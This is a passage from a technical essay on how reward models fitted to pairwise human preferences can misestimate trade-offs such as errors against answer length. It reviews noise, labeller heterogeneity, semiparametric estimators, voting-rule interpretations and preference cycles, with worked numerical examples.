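The same result holds for non-Gaussian gaps if, among pairs with the same utility gap d, the average gap in each attribute is proportional to d. If v is the list of those proportions, the left side of the first equation becomes v · E[d · G(d)]. Setting b = cβ turns the right side into v · E[d · σ(cd)], so one number c can satisfy the condition for every attribute. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved a general version of this for likelihood-type estimates with an arbitrary true link function. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*,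 had earlier given conditions for discrete choice models.

*A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) describes the direction of β as measuring how far one attribute can substitute for another, which is an exchange rate. It also bounds the bias of least squares when the proportionality condition fails.

The condition holds for any β if the gaps have an elliptical distribution, meaning one whose density has elliptical contours, like the Gaussian. Answers to prompts are unlikely to satisfy the condition exactly, because errors come in whole numbers, many pairs have the same number of errors, and a few pairs may differ enormously in length. The result also requires the chance of choosing A to depend on the attributes only through the utility gap.

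### When errors are harder to compare than lengths

Anyone can see which of two answers is longer, but finding a factual error takes knowledge or a search. Suppose the noise is therefore twice as large when labellers compare errors (k = 2 in the notation of the second section) as when they compare lengths (k = 1), and that each pair differs in only one attribute. An answer with one fewer error then wins σ(1/2) = 62% of the time, and one that is 1,000 words shorter wins σ(1) = 73% of the time, although the two improvements are worth the same.

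The logit fit gives coefficients of −0.5 per error and −0.1 per 100 words. Both signs are right, but the ratio is 5 instead of 10. A reward model with these coefficients misranks every pair in which the more accurate answer is between 500 and 1,000 words longer for each error it avoids.

The developer can't detect this from the training data, because the fitted model reproduces every choice frequency exactly. More data just narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer. With 5,000 pairs that differ by one error and 5,000 that differ by 1,000 words, the 95% interval runs from about 435 to 565 words per error. Some analysts use "robust" standard errors, which allow for a misspecified model, but these correct only the width of the interval, not its centre. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, finds little justification for them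 in discrete choice models, because misspecification usually makes the estimates converge to the wrong values.

The developer needs pairs in which one answer has fewer errors and the other is shorter. An answer with one fewer error and 500 extra words wins 62% of the time if k = 1 and 56% if k = 2. With 1,000 extra words, it wins 50% of the time in both cases. The developer can therefore find the right trade-off rate between errors and words by looking for the number of extra words at which people choose each answer equally often. This works however noisy the comparison is, provided the noise favours neither answer.

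The developer can instead fit a separate noise level for each type of comparison. *Scaled Link Functions and Generalized Likelihood Inferences for Heterogeneous Binary Response Data* (1994) describes binary regressions that estimate scale parameters along with the coefficients. This too requires mixed pairs, because pairs that differ only in errors reveal only the coefficient on errors divided by its k.

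### Labels given at random

Now suppose the noise is logistic and equally large for all pairs, but a tenth of the labels are coin flips because some labellers were tired or clicked without reading. The chance of choosing A becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(d), which never exceeds 95%. This is another link function, so the ratio would stay at 10 if the attribute gaps were Gaussian.

But suppose that some pairs differ only by 4 errors and the rest only by 1,000 words, so the utility gaps are 4 and 1. Without coin flips, the better answer would win 98.2% and 73.1% of the time. With them, it wins 93.4% and 70.8%, which correspond to log-odds of 2.65 and 0.89. Dividing 2.65 by 4 errors and 0.89 by 10 (the length difference in hundreds of words) gives the coefficients in the third row below.

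| Share of labels that are coin flips | Coefficient on errors | Coefficient on 100 words | Words per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | −0.100 | 1,000 |
| 5% | −0.78 | −0.094 | 830 |
| 10% | −0.66 | −0.089 | 750 |
| 20% | −0.51 | −0.078 | 660 |

Coin flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, and here the larger gaps come from errors. If the pairs instead differed by 1 error or by 4,000 words, the same 10% of coin flips would raise the rate to about 1,340 words. If they differed by 1 error or by 1,000 words, both coefficients would shrink equally and the rate would be correct. A study that aims to measure an exchange rate should therefore use pairs in which the two attributes matter about equally, so that the choice frequencies are similar.

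Noise with thinner tails than the logistic distribution has the opposite effect. If the noise in the utility gap is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.7, the pairs with 4 errors or 1,000 words give about 1,220 words per error.

The coefficients have the correct signs in all these cases because each pair varies a single attribute. The signs may be wrong when attributes vary together. Suppose that 10% of choices are still coin flips. In half the pairs, the better answer has one error fewer and the same length, while in the other half it has four errors fewer and is 1,000 words shorter. The better answer wins 70.8% and 94.4% of the time, which are log-odds of 0.89 and 2.82. The logit model gets an error coefficient of −0.89 from the first kind of pair, so it predicts log-odds of 3.54 from four errors alone. The actual figure for the second kind is only 2.82, and the model can fit it only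 by treating shorter answers as worse. It therefore gives length a coefficient of +0.07 per 100 words, although everyone dislikes length.

A developer who knows what share of labels are coin flips can build it into the likelihood, which becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(d) if the share is 10%. The developer can estimate the share by including some pairs with an indisputable answer. A 5% error rate on those pairs would suggest that about 10% of labels are random, because a coin flip picks the right answer half the time. The estimate would be too low if labellers take more care over easy pairs, and too high if some of the "indisputable" answers are wrong.

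### When nearly everyone agrees

If every labeller rejects answers that contain a dangerous drug dose, the best-fitting score gap between those answers and the others is infinite. This problem, called perfect separation, also stopped Reusens and colleagues from estimating some of their hotel prices.

A reward model still ends up with a finite gap, because training stops and developers often penalise large weights. The stopping point and the penalty then determine the exchange rate. In the simplest case, a single weight w on dangerous errors starts at zero and follows the gradient of the loss, while the weight on length has already settled at −0.1. After training time t (roughly the number of steps times the learning rate), the size of w satisfies |w| + exp(|w|) = t + 1. If training runs to convergence with a penalty of λw²/2, it satisfies 1/(1 + exp(|w|)) = λ|w|.

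| What limits the weight | Size of the weight | Words per dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at t = 10 | 2.2 | 2,200 |
| Stopping at t = 100 | 4.6 | 4,600 |
| Stopping at t = 1,000 | 6.9 | 6,900 |
| Penalty λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| Penalty λ = 0.01 | 3.4 | 3,400 |
| Penalty λ = 0.001 | 5.2 | 5,200 |

The labels are identical in all six rows. They show that a dangerous dose is bad, but don't show how bad.

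A few dissenting labels make the best-fitting gap finite but not reliable. If the safe answer wins 99.9% of the time, the true log-odds are 6.9. A sample of 1,000 such labels has a 37% chance of containing no dissenters, which would make the estimate infinite. With two dissenters, the estimate would be 6.2. If the dissenters clicked the wrong button, the estimate measures the rate of misclicks.

The assumed curve also matters most when choices are lopsided. Suppose a response with one fewer error wins 75% of the time, and a response with 1,000 fewer words wins 60% of the time. One error is then worth 2,710 words under the logit and 2,660 under the probit, which assumes Gaussian noise. If the win rates are instead 99.9% and 75%, one error is worth 6,290 words under the logit and 4,580 under the probit. In Whitfill and Slocum's comparison of a spelling mistake with dangerous medical advice,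 the fitted difference would therefore depend largely on the assumed curve, when training stops and a few labels.

### Estimating the curve along with the score

If the curve is unknown, a developer can try to learn it from the data. Econometricians call such methods semiparametric, because they specify how attributes combine into utility but leave the curve, or link function, open. Whatever the curve, two kinds of improvement that win equally often must be worth the same. If removing one error and cutting 1,000 words both win 71% of the time, one error is worth 1,000 words, whether or not some choices are coin flips.

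Estimating the trade-off without assuming the logit curve requires data in which the utility gaps vary in size. In the coin-flip example, every pair differs either by 4 errors or by 1,000 words, so there are only two choice frequencies, 93.4% for errors and 70.8% for words. If the curve can take any increasing shape, these frequencies show only that 4 errors matter more than 1,000 words, and any rate above 250 words per error fits the data perfectly.

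*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Like DPO, its methods train the language model directly, and the score is implicit in how far the model's output probabilities move from their starting values. Kallus shows that this score is identifiable up to its scale and a constant for each prompt, which is enough to determine exchange rates within a prompt. The argument relies on utility gaps adding up. If A is better than B by u and B is better than C by v, then A is better than C by u + v. Stretching the gaps by a rising curve m preserves this only if m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), which requires m to be a straight line through zero. The data must therefore allow comparisons among at least three answers to the same prompt, over a suitable range of gaps.

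He proposes three ways of training:

- **PSPO** alternates between improving the language model and fitting the best rising curve to the current gaps.
- **OSPO** estimates the curve by smoothing, taking the average label among pairs with similar gaps. Its loss can't distinguish a score from its negative, so he sets the sign afterwards from the correlation between gaps and labels.
- **RSPO** avoids estimating a curve by comparing pairs with other pairs. The version he tests still uses a logistic loss.

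Kallus ran 1,000 simulations, each with 1,000 preference pairs, and distorted the logistic curve by averaging two shifted copies of it. At the strongest distortion, an answer that is better by 1 wins only 56% of the time and one that is better by 2 wins 94%. Under a logit model, these win rates would imply that the second gap is 11.5 times the first. All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As the distortion grew, the average rewards of DPO and RSPO fell, though RSPO held up better under mild distortion. PSPO stayed roughly level but did less well overall, and OSPO did best throughout.

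A second test used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 5,000 prompts and preferences again simulated, but from the scores of an existing reward model. The pattern was similar, but OSPO and PSPO were less stable, and RSPO was the steadiest. The test had only four repetitions, so Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. Neither test measures how far human choices depart from the logistic curve, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown.

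Leaving the curve open can require much more data. For one class of flexible scores, halving the error that Kallus guarantees would take about 16 times as many pairs with OSPO and about 4,096 times as many with RSPO. These are worst-case guarantees, and for simple scores both methods come close to the usual rule that four times the data halves the error.

All three methods also assume that one curve applies to every pair, so they would not correct the unequal noise that gave 500 words per error. Kallus discusses an older method that would correct it, Charles Manski's maximum score estimator. It assumes only that the better answer wins more than half the time, and picks the coefficients that rank the chosen answer first as often as possible. For a score that is a weighted sum of listed attributes, the estimator's error falls with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight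 times as much data. For more flexible scores, such as a neural network's, the assumption is generally too weak to determine anything beyond which answer is better.

### Using length as a measuring stick

*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed for sports results. If someone applied it to answers, it would directly estimate the trade-off between length and errors, in words per error. The method needs one continuous attribute, called a special regressor, and length could be that attribute.

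Suppose answer A has one fewer error than answer B, and the length gap varies widely across such pairs. If an error is worth 1,000 words and there is no noise, labellers choose the longer answer exactly when A is longer by up to 1,000 words. The width of that range is the exchange rate. Noise widens the range for some choices and narrows it for others, but if its mean is zero, the average width is still 1,000 words. Song and colleagues estimate this average without assuming a particular shape for the noise. They weight each choice of the longer answer by one divided by the density of its length gap, so that common gaps don't count for more than rare ones.

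Their main version requires the noise to be independent of all the attributes, but they note that it only needs to be independent of the special regressor once the other attributes are fixed. Comparisons of errors could then be noisier than comparisons of length, as long as the length gap didn't affect the noise.

The method also needs length gaps wide enough to outweigh everything else, including the noise. With logistic noise of the size assumed here, covering 96% of the noise and one error would take gaps of up to 5,000 words in both directions. Few datasets contain such pairs, and labellers may not read them properly.

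In simulations with about 5,000 comparisons and Gaussian noise, the method's estimates of two coefficients of size 0.5 had a standard deviation of 0.025 and almost no bias. When the noise was logistic, its estimates were biased by about 0.03, while an ordinary logit fit had almost no bias.

Song and colleagues also report that the logit's estimates of competitors' strength are biased by up to 0.22 when the noise isn't standard logistic. Much of this bias comes from fixing one of the logit's coefficients at 1, which prevents the fit from adjusting its scale. The bias reaches 0.21 even when the noise is logistic but less spread out than the standard version, a case in which an unrestricted logit would get all the ratios right. The logit's other coefficients were nearly unbiased under every kind of noise, but the simulation's design guarantees this. The true coefficients exactly cancel the other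 attributes' correlation with the special regressor, so the outcome doesn't depend on those attributes. The comparison is therefore little help in judging how a wrong curve affects exchange rates.

Their real example suggests how imprecise the estimates can be. They used the 1,230 games of the 2018–19 NBA season to estimate the effect of playing at home, measured in units of their special regressor, a gap in winning percentages. The estimate was 0.065, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.122, so the top of the interval is about 15 times the bottom. The unit is also hard to interpret, because in their coding a better recent record goes with fewer wins.

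### Agreement and response time as signs of strength

Developers can also collect more information about each choice. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signs of how strong a preference is, such as how quickly a labeller answered or how many labellers agreed. People tend to choose faster when the difference between two responses is large, but some people are faster than others, so the method compares response times only within a group, such as the choices of one labeller.

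Within each group, ResponseRank sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an artificial item with a value of zero at the bottom. It then trains the score gaps to reproduce this order. If the gaps are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability of the order 1, 2, 3, zero is

[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + 1)] × [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + 1)] × [exp(s₃) / (exp(s₃) + 1)].

The last factor is the ordinary logit probability, so a group with a single comparison gives the logit loss. The method needs no formula linking seconds to utility, because the signal only has to rise with strength within a group. But it still makes assumptions about noise, since its ranking formula, the Plackett–Luce model, is an extension of the logit.

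On simulated choices with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the logit's accuracy with 61–83% of the data. The results on real labels depended on the signal. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair, and repeated the training 30 times.

| Signal of strength | Result compared with the ordinary logit | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four labellers | 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 | Several labels for every pair |
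| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant (p = 0.41) | One more question per pair |
| Response time | Poor | A timestamp for each choice |

Labellers in MultiPref also had to explain their choices and rate several qualities, which may have obscured the link between response time and preference strength. When ResponseRank used agreement between labellers as its signal, it matched the logit's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs. It may not have needed fewer labels, since each pair had four, and a developer could have used those to label four different pairs.

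Some of the benefit may come from limiting how far the gaps grow. Even with random strength rankings, ResponseRank beat the logit on held-out MultiPref pairs after three passes through the training data, but not on RewardBench 2. The logit did better on MultiPref after two passes than after three, while the reverse was true on RewardBench 2, so the choice of when to stop training matters in real reward models too.

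Kaufmann and colleagues measured accuracy and, in the simulations, how well predicted utility gaps correlated with true ones, but they did not measure exchange rates between attributes. Neither labeller agreement nor response times would necessarily correct those rates. In the example with unequal noise, an answer with one fewer error wins 62% of the time, and an answer with 700 fewer words wins 67%. Labellers therefore agree more about the 700 words, and a ranking by agreement would treat the preference for the shorter answer as stronger, although 700 fewer words are worth only 0.7 of an error. Response times could mislead in the same direction, because checking a fact takes longer than noticing that an answer is long.

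## When one utility function does not describe the people who chose

In the examples of misleading noise, every labeller had the same utility function. Real labellers weigh the attributes differently, which economists call heterogeneity. A single score fitted to all their choices can then be wrong even if each person follows the logit model exactly.

Suppose a longer answer is worth 1 unit more than a shorter one to 70% of labellers, and 4 units less to the other 30%. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the shorter answer has the higher average utility. The first group chooses the longer answer σ(1) = 73.1% of the time, and the second chooses it σ(−4) = 1.8% of the time. Overall, the longer answer wins 51.7% of comparisons. The logit model converts this into a score gap of log(0.517/0.483), or about +0.07, so the reward model scores the longer answer higher even though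 its average utility is lower.

Making the loss much worse hardly changes the fit. If the 30% lost 400 units instead of 4, the average would fall to −119.3, but the fitted gap would only fall to +0.05. At a loss of 4, these labellers already reject the longer answer almost every time, so a bigger loss can't add many more votes against it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a general version of this example. With a loss of 4, the fitted gap has the wrong sign whenever people who like length make up between 68% and 80% of the population.

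Detecting this problem requires more than one choice from each labeller. With one choice each, the mixed population looks the same as a uniform population in which everyone has a utility gap of +0.07, because both choose the longer answer 51.7% of the time. But in the mixed population, someone who picks the longer answer once probably likes length, and will pick the longer answer again in a similar pair 72% of the time, compared with 52% in the uniform population. Developers can only run this check if they record who made each choice.

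### Firm preferences count for less

Differences between people also distort exchange rates. Aouad and colleagues show that if the attribute gaps are Gaussian, the fitted coefficients are proportional to a weighted average of people's coefficients. The proof applies the previous section's argument from Stein's lemma to each person. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs, where p is that person's chance of choosing answer A. The weight is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and close to zero for someone who is nearly always certain.

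Suppose 80% of labellers have the utility −0.5e − 0.1L, with errors and length measured as before. The other 20% are specialists who mind errors ten times as much, so their utility is −5e − 0.1L. Averaged over all labellers, the coefficients are −1.4 and −0.1, which gives a rate of 1,400 words per error. If the gaps in errors and length are independent, with standard deviations of 1 error and 300 words, an ordinary labeller has a weight of about 0.23 and a specialist about 0.075. The specialists then have 7.5% of the total influence, although they are 20% of the labellers, and the fitted rate is about 840 words per error.

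Searching for a tie doesn't solve this problem, although it gave the right rate when comparisons of errors were noisier than comparisons of length. In this population, an answer with one fewer error ties when it is about 990 words longer, and an answer with four fewer errors ties when it is about 2,510 words longer, or 630 words per error. The specialists already vote almost unanimously for the more accurate answer when the gap is one error, so widening the gap mostly adds votes from people who care less about errors.

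### Counting correct rankings instead of fitting log-odds

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator as a replacement for the logit loss. Like Manski's maximum score estimator, it ranks the chosen answer first as often as possible, and its error shrinks just as slowly. They add a condition under which the method recovers the ranking by average utility when people disagree.

If people's utility gaps between two answers are spread symmetrically around the average gap, answer A wins a majority over answer B exactly when its average utility is higher. A person's utility for A minus their utility for B can be written as d + ε, where d is the population average and ε is that person's deviation from it. Symmetry means that deviations of ε and −ε are equally common. If d is zero, people with these deviations choose A with probabilities σ(ε) and σ(−ε), which add up to 1, so A wins exactly half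 the time. Raising d raises everyone's chance of choosing A, so A wins more than half the time when d is positive and less than half when d is negative.

In one of their examples, the logit gets the average coefficients wrong even under symmetry. Half the population gives quality a coefficient of 2 and length a coefficient of −1, while the other half cares only about length and gives it +1. On average, quality has a coefficient of 1 and length has a coefficient of zero. The people who care about quality have firmer preferences, so the logit gives them less weight. When the gaps in quality and length between responses are independent and standard normal, the logit's coefficient on length is positive and 23% as large as its coefficient on quality. The sign estimator would correctly give length a coefficient of zero.

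Symmetry holds in the most common economic model of heterogeneity, a mixed logit in which coefficients are normally distributed across people. It fails for the specialists and in the 70/30 example. In that example, the longer answer wins a majority despite its lower average utility, so the sign estimator would also get the sign wrong.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, or "digital twins", each based on one American's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each person's survey answers and recorded the probability that it would prefer each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a utility function with 2,880 coefficients to each twin and treated the average of these functions as the truth.

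| Measure, with 200,000 training labels | Logit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between fitted and true average coefficients | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 12% | 8% |

An angle of 0° would mean that every ratio of coefficients was correct, but at 41° some ratios could be badly wrong. If only two attributes mattered, and mattered equally, a 41° error would make one count 14 times as much as the other. With 2,880 features, the error can spread across many of them, so we can infer little from the angle about any single exchange rate.

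The twins were also fairly alike, perhaps because one language model simulated all of them. Across random pairs of twins and questions, their choice probabilities differed by only 10 percentage points on average. When Aouad and colleagues increased the variance of the twins' coefficients twelvefold, the logit misranked 18% of pairs and the sign estimator 11%. But the logit's angle rose only from 63° to 74°, which suggests that much of the original error came from something other than differences among the twins, such as the difficulty of estimating 2,880 coefficients.

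### The fitted score as a count of wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) compared the logit fit to an election. Their theorem, as restated by Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, is that standard reward learning ranks answers by Borda count. Under this voting rule, each voter gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it.

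When each answer has its own score and labellers compare every pair equally often, minimizing the logit loss makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it also has more actual wins. The fit therefore ranks answers by their total wins, regardless of which answers they beat.

In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' example, two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three people rank blue first, red second and green third. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, although most people prefer blue to red. If a random member of the group judges each comparison, a logit model fitted to the choices scores red at about 1.55, blue at 1.24 and green at 0. It predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, but the actual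 rate is 40%.

Without green, blue would score higher than red. A weak answer that nobody puts first can therefore change which of two good answers a reward model scores higher, through the comparisons it loses. Similarly, adding many pairs that one group decides easily can shift the fitted exchange rate between attributes, even if what people want stays the same.

### Letting the strength of preferences vary

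Another response to heterogeneity is to put it into the likelihood. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace DPO's usual choice probability with

P(A chosen) = E[σ(m · Δ)],

where Δ is the model's score gap and m is a random multiplier. The multiplier is always positive and follows a lognormal or gamma distribution, whose shape the method learns along with the language model. A large m describes someone who chooses decisively, and a small one describes someone who is nearly indifferent.

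Because m is positive, labellers can differ in how strongly they prefer an answer but not in which answer they prefer. MixDPO would still score the longer answer higher in the 70/30 example, since the expected probability exceeds one half only if Δ is positive. Multiplying the whole score by m also leaves every exchange rate unchanged, so the method assumes that all labellers trade errors against words at the same rate. In effect, MixDPO learns a more flexible link function. A full mixed logit would let the coefficients on errors and length vary separately, though estimating this variation usually requires several choices from each labeller.

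Imai and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, including PRISM, which has more than 1,500 annotators with recorded demographics. They report that overall performance improved by 11.2 points for the language model Pythia-2.8B. On PRISM, the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers also rose when each demographic group counted equally. That gap grows if the model simply becomes more decisive, so a larger gap doesn't show that the model's trade-offs are closer to anyone's.

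### Should average utility be the target?

Aouad and colleagues take average utility as the standard and defend it with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both rank gambles by expected utility, that society treats people alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these conditions, society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that their own utilities concern outcomes that are certain, not gambles.

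A larger difficulty is that we can infer utility from choices only relative to choice noise, which can differ between people. If the 30% who dislike length lose only 1 unit but choose with a quarter of the usual noise, their choices would be the same as before. But the average in comparable units would be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so the reward model would have the right sign.

People can differ widely in how consistently they choose. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so every question had a correct answer. A given difference changed the log-odds six times as much for the most sensitive person as for the least. If labellers vary as widely, averaging their logit coefficients gives extra influence to careful people as well as to people who care strongly. The dollar prices discussed earlier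 avoid this problem but depend on what a dollar is worth to each person.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue instead that the majority's preferences should decide. By that standard, the logit gets the sign right in the 70/30 example but ranks red and blue wrongly. Majority rule needs no common unit of utility, but it gives the same result whether the minority finds a longer answer mildly irritating or dangerously confusing. The logit fit doesn't reliably match either standard, and someone has to choose between them before a ratio check can use "people's" exchange rate.

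### What labellers did not notice

Even if labellers agree about what they want, one person may examine some pairs more effectively than others. Xing models the log-odds of choosing A over B as

log-odds = η + a · Δ*,

where Δ* is the utility gap that the labeller would see after careful study, a is the attention multiplier for that pair, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first answer. The inspiration is rational inattention, an economic theory in which people stop examining their options when further effort costs more than it is worth. A result near 50–50 can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that the difference between them is hard to see.

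If a is the same for every pair, it only rescales the score and does no harm. In the previous section, comparisons of errors were noisier, which corresponds to a smaller a for pairs that differ in errors. Xing shows that when a varies from pair to pair, the fit can also reverse a ranking, even if people choose the better answer more than half the time in every comparison.

A concrete version of Xing's three-answer example has a technical answer, A, with no errors and two plainly written answers, B with one error and C with two. Each error lowers utility by 1 unit, and nobody cares about style. But labellers struggle to compare the technical answer with either plain one, while they can easily compare the two plain ones with each other.

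| Pair | True utility gap | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| B against C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |

If each pair appears equally often, the logit scores are about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because it has the most wins overall, mainly because it beats C so often. A reward model based on errors and plain writing would reproduce these scores by letting plain writing offset 1.2 errors, although the labellers give plain writing no weight.

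A more flexible network or more labels of the same kind won't recover the true utilities. Xing proves that any set of utilities can explain any set of choice frequencies if defaults are free to vary by pair. Without defaults, any utilities that rank each pair as the majority did will fit, if the attention multipliers can take whatever values they need. The labels in the example therefore show that A is better than B and B is better than C, but not whether the gap between A and B is 1 or 100.

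Attention also determines how many labels it takes to learn even the direction of a preference. For small gaps, the minimum number is proportional to 1/(a · Δ*)², so halving attention quadruples it. This gives developers a reason to spend money on fact-checking tools or longer reviews instead of more labels. In the bar experiment, response times provided information about the size of the gap that single choices did not. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

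### More than two answers on the menu

The logit model also restricts how choices can change when a new option is added. It implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the relative chances of choosing two options don't depend on what else is on offer. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with guesses at someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" are each chosen half the time. Adding "feline", which means the same as "cat", should split the cat lovers' choices and leave "dog" with half. But a logit model with equal scores for all three gives each a third.

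Similar answers can split the vote only when developers show labellers more than two answers at a time. Suppose 70% of people want an informative answer and 30% want a concise one, and each set contains three similar informative answers and one concise answer. The informative answers split the 70%, so each is chosen about 23% of the time, while the concise answer is chosen 30% of the time. The logit therefore scores the concise answer higher than each informative one by log(30/23.3), or about 0.25. With one answer of each kind, it would score the informative answer higher by log(70/30), or about 0.85.

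Treating the favourite as the winner of three separate pairs doesn't help. Out of 100 sets, the concise answer is the favourite in 30 and beats three informative answers each time, for 90 wins. In the other 70, an informative answer is the favourite, but it beats the concise answer only once, for 70 wins, so the fitted gap is again 0.25 in the wrong direction. Asking for a full ranking would fix this, because people who want information would rank all three informative answers above the concise one.

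Xu and colleagues produced this reversal in a reward model based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with concise answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the labellers, who wanted an informative answer 70% of the time. The reward model correctly predicted about 70% of new pairwise choices when trained on pairs, but less than 50% when trained on sets of four answers, three of them from GPT-4. With only one question and simulated labellers, we can't tell how large the effect is in ordinary data, but its cause is simple enough that the effect should occur wherever a set contains near-duplicates.

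Some training methods can misrepresent people's preferences even when the data are pairwise comparisons. Xu and colleagues also examine inclusive learning, which scores an answer by the log of its probability under a language model. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 equivalent phrasings to one with 100. To match their choices, each phrasing of the preferred idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the other. The preferred idea's 10 phrasings then have a combined probability of 15/115, or 13%, although 60% of people prefer it. Longer messages usually have more possible phrasings, so Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour longer messages.

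The colour example violates a different principle that social choice theorists also call independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a third option must not change how a group ranks two others. The Borda count violates this principle even when people compare only two options at a time.

### When no score fits the choices

Sometimes no assignment of scores can reproduce people's choices. Suppose Ana ranks red above blue above green, Bob ranks green above red above blue, and Carla ranks blue above green above red. Red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent. The logit gives all three colours the same score, so it predicts a 50–50 split for every comparison, when each one splits 67–33.

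Xing gives an exact test for this. Scores can reproduce the choice frequencies only if the log-odds around every loop of comparisons add up to zero. For the colours, the sum is 3 × log 2, or about 2.08. Choices can also fail the test when the majorities don't go in a circle. In the example with limited attention, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.2, 1.0 and −0.2, which add up to 1.0.

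Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each language model as an option. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise would produce on average (p = 0.008). The excess was no longer significant at the 5% level when he counted ties as half a win for each model (p = 0.06). No set of scores, one per model, fits the 15,001 votes exactly, but the best set loses only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. Xing notes that the cycles could come from differences between people or prompts instead of limited attention.

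Giving a reward model richer features doesn't remove preference cycles, and can expose more of them. The model's loss beyond that of the best possible prediction is exactly the sum of two parts. Richer features shrink the part that comes from answers the features can't distinguish, but enlarge the part that comes from disagreements no score can represent.

In the colour example, a model whose features can't distinguish red from blue has only two options to compare, "red or blue" and "green", and each wins half the time. A single score fits these results, so all of the model's excess loss comes from the missing distinction. When a model can distinguish all three colours, its data contain the full cycle, but it still predicts 50% for every pair. Its excess loss is the same 0.057 per comparison, but all of it comes from the disagreement.

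Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest dropping the score in such cases and training the language model towards a "maximal lottery", a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a majority vote. The model would then choose each colour a third of the time in the circular example, and always choose blue in the example with five voters. Since the method has no score, developers who use it would have to measure exchange rates from the language model's choices.

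### Judging a step by where it leads

A score can also fail because people judge something other than the sum that a developer has assumed. In robotics and games, labellers often compare short stretches of behaviour, and developers usually assume that they prefer the stretch with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge regret, which is how much a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. When actions have predictable results,

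regret = V(start) − (reward earned + V(end)),

where V is the most reward obtainable from a position onwards.

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal. If it moves two steps towards the goal, it scores −2 and has three steps left, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it moves two steps away, it also scores −2 but has seven steps left, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A logit based on summed reward predicts a 50–50 choice between the two moves, while one based on regret predicts that 98% of people will prefer the move towards the goal.

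Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game whose rewards they explained in dollars. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people and measured how well each model predicted choices it had not been fitted to. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the stretch that left the vehicle better placed. Reward functions learned from these choices led to near-optimal driving under both models with enough data, but the regret model did so more often with small samples.

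The choice between the two models makes no difference when people compare complete answers to the same prompt, because both answers start from the same position and nothing follows them. It could matter when they compare single turns in a conversation or single steps by an AI agent. If a 30-word clarifying question prevents an error two turns later, a labeller may prefer it to an immediate guess. A developer who assumes the labeller judged only that turn would see extra words but no fewer errors, and could conclude that people prefer longer responses.

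## Length against quality: what has been measured

People who rate or compare answers tend to favour longer ones, but not necessarily because they want more words. They may value the information in the extra words, or take length as a sign of accuracy that they can't check for themselves. Longer answers may also be better in some way that nobody measured, for instance because stronger language models write more. When the evidence comes from a reward model's scores, the model may exaggerate a preference that people really have. A bonus for length is roughly what people want only if they value the extra information, and even then it shouldn't apply to padding.

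### What people rewarded in short answers

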